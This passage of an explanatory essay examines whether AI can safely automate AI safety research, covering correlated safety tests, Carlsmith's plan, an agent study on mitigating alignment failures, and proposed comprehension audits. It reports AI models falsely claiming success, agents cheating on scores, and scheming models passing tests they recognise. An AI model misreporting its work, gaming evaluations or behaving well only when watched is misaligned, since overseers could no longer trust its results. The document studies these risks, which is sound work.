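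Training on human approval is one reason to expect errors that reviewers miss, and another is that AI systems make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might check every line of the code and overlook the name. An AI might also find a correct solution that relies on concepts no person can understand, and reviewers couldn't tell it from a wrong one.

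Many current errors are easier to catch. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time, and a reviewer could discover these false reports by running the code. Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that AI-written safety research could contain more errors after review than human research does. They don't measure either error rate, and human researchers also have to rely on proxies.

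Later experiments or practical failures would usually expose such errors, but a developer that deploys a scheming model because of an optimistic assessment might not be able to correct the mistake. Developers can still learn from the failures of weaker models, but they would need to recognise when a model had become too dangerous for this approach. The argument shows how the plan could fail but does not establish how likely that is.

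### Ten results that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound, because someone has to combine the results. Suppose a new model passes ten tests for a hidden goal. A safe model would pass each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, so each pass favours safety by 3 to 1. If the tests are independent, these ratios multiply:

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{10} = 3^{10} \approx 59{,}000$$

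Someone who started at even odds would now think there was only about a 1 in 59,000 chance that the model was unsafe.

Now suppose that all ten tests assume the model can't tell a test from real use, and that this assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe model can behave well whenever it recognises a test, so it also passes each one with probability 0.9. The combined ratio is then

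$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.8 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 5$$

At 5 to 1, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 1 in 6.

| Tests passed | Ratio if the tests are independent | Ratio if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

A thousand more tests of the same kind wouldn't raise the ratio above 5. Almost all the remaining risk is that the assumption is false, in which case the tests can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. One more test that didn't depend on the assumption would raise the ratio to 15. A study that reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20 to 2 percent would raise it to 50. An AI that can produce hundreds of studies makes it easy to add more tests that rely on the same assumption, which are the least useful kind of evidence.

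Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of why AI models behave as they do. If the papers state the theory, a reviewer can take their shared reliance on it into account. Mistakes that the AI researchers share because they have the same weights and training data are harder to account for, as is a blind spot that the reviewer shares with other reviewers. A group of papers can also depend on one another in a way that comparing any two of them doesn't reveal.

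A reviewer could ask an AI to pick out a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but the reviewer would depend on the AI's judgement of which papers matter. Debate doesn't yet solve this problem either. It breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Safety engineers have proposed mapping these dependencies as a network, which would make the calculation more reliable if somebody has noticed the dependencies.

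### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, although he too thinks people are poor judges of research they can evaluate only by thinking about it. His first goal is an AI that can safely do safety research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects building one to be easier than making a superintelligence safe. Such an AI could then do much of the remaining work far faster than people.

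Carlsmith would begin by automating the research that experiments or formal methods can check. Developers could then do a huge amount of it to improve how people evaluate everything else, such as overall safety cases and theories of how AI might become dangerous. This plan would be circular if building the first AI researchers required much of this hard-to-evaluate work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't, just as building an AI physicist might not require doing much physics.

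Some of the experiments he suggests are forms of sandwiching. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate helps people find the ones they had missed. Philosophers often agree on whether an objection is a good one, even when they disagree about the larger question, so researchers would have some standard to test against.

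Carlsmith also wants evidence about the AI that produced the research. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, but a superintelligence could, so the same alibi from it would be weak evidence. Developers could study how a model's behaviour changes as tasks become harder to check, and use interpretability to learn what it is trying to do. A scheming model could distort much of this evidence, so his plan also requires developers to prevent or detect scheming.

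Companies have commercial reasons to solve some of these problems, since they also want AI to do research in biology and other sciences. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because the solutions might come too late and because a company can repeat a failed training run more easily than it can recover from a flawed safety case.

In a reply to the essay, Wentworth argued that experimental science already depends on the kind of judgement Carlsmith hopes to leave until later. He had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably have produced the same two numbers. Wentworth thought the shorter time was how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between cells, which researchers had mistaken for reabsorption.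 He expects that some AI safety experiments also fail to measure what the researchers think they measure.

Carlsmith would still count this as research that people can check, because he classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity took great conceptual insight, but it made testable predictions. Similarly, if an AI suggested that the shorter time was measuring drift, people could test that with an experiment. Wentworth worries more about an AI reviewer reporting that nothing is missing from a paper, which is as hard to verify as a report that a program has no bugs.

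Developers could at least measure how often AI reviewers overlook known flaws by giving them papers whose mistakes came to light only after the models' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest testing AI researchers on completed projects they haven't seen. Such tests are a practical way to carry out part of Carlsmith's plan, but they cover only mistakes that someone eventually noticed. AI safety is a young field, so many of its mistakes may still be undiscovered.

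### Ten failures with benchmarks

An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, suggests that AI can already automate some of the safety research that is easiest to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten known problems, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to mitigate it by retraining a small open model. They could try many methods, each with about half an hour of training on one chip.

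The researchers scored each of the agents' methods by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. They used a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. They rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents.

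On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the original model on the held-back benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also nearly always appeared in Petri, an audit in which one AI invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the responses. Optimising a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over, which suggests that using several different proxies mattered.

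For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the highest-scoring of roughly 150, and the top score among that many attempts is usually partly due to luck. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point made no clear difference.

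These tests are good evidence that the retrained models behave better in the kinds of situations tested, including some the agents hadn't optimised for. The tests can't show how a model would behave if it could tell a test from real use, or reveal problems nobody has written a test for. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

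Their check on general abilities was also fairly weak, because it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every reported method still passed.

AI did much of the checking as well. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, examined their code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in Petri. The models may therefore share blind spots, as in the example of the ten tests. After the runs, a monitor and a second review by Claude found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, and none of the cheating produced a method that the study reported. The true number could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

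In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to be better aligned. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is closer to the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where a weaker model helps make its successor safe. But the score came from Petri, and Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so Petri was not the independent test it had been in the main study.

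People still chose the ten problems and the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues envision people continuing to build the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that AI finds. The study therefore supports the first part of Carlsmith's plan, but it didn't test whether AI can help people judge which benchmarks matter or whether good scores mean that a model is safe.

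### Testing the people in charge

People can't judge safety research well if they don't understand it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he now "barely look[s] at raw code". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a proposal from October 2026, would require developers to show that the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. According to the proposal, no published safety scheme for leading AI developers makes this a condition of continuing.

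Independent auditors would select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it. They would then question the team that approved it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The team could use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one team member would have to answer adequately. Auditors would expect the team to understand the design, the code and the research decisions thoroughly, and to be reasonably familiar with the results. They wouldn't expect the team to explain inner workings of the model that nobody in the field could explain.

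The auditors would also try to find out whether the team understood the work when it approved it, so cramming before the meeting shouldn't help. If the team failed, the developer would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until someone had fixed the gap in understanding. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release systems, and the developer would have to withdraw the affected ones. Individual staff would face no disciplinary action, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

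Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything to discover a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of all work would fail, the probability that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. If only 5 percent would fail, 17 audits have a 58 percent chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99 percent. Auditors could improve these odds by choosing work that shows signs of little human review, but they could still miss a single badly understood project.

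The auditors would also need long-term access to a company's code and staff. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. That would make comprehension audits possible, but the plan doesn't include a commitment to run them.

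If developers adopted the audits, they would sometimes have to hold back correct AI research because nobody on the team could explain it. That might be reasonable while AI researchers still make mistakes that people can catch, but developers would lose more if the best solutions depended on arguments that no person could follow.

Research can be wrong even when the team understands it. A team could explain the design and results of all ten tests for a hidden goal without having considered that the model might recognise a test. An auditor who thought of this could ask about it, but if she also assumed that the model wouldn't recognise a test, she would pass the team.
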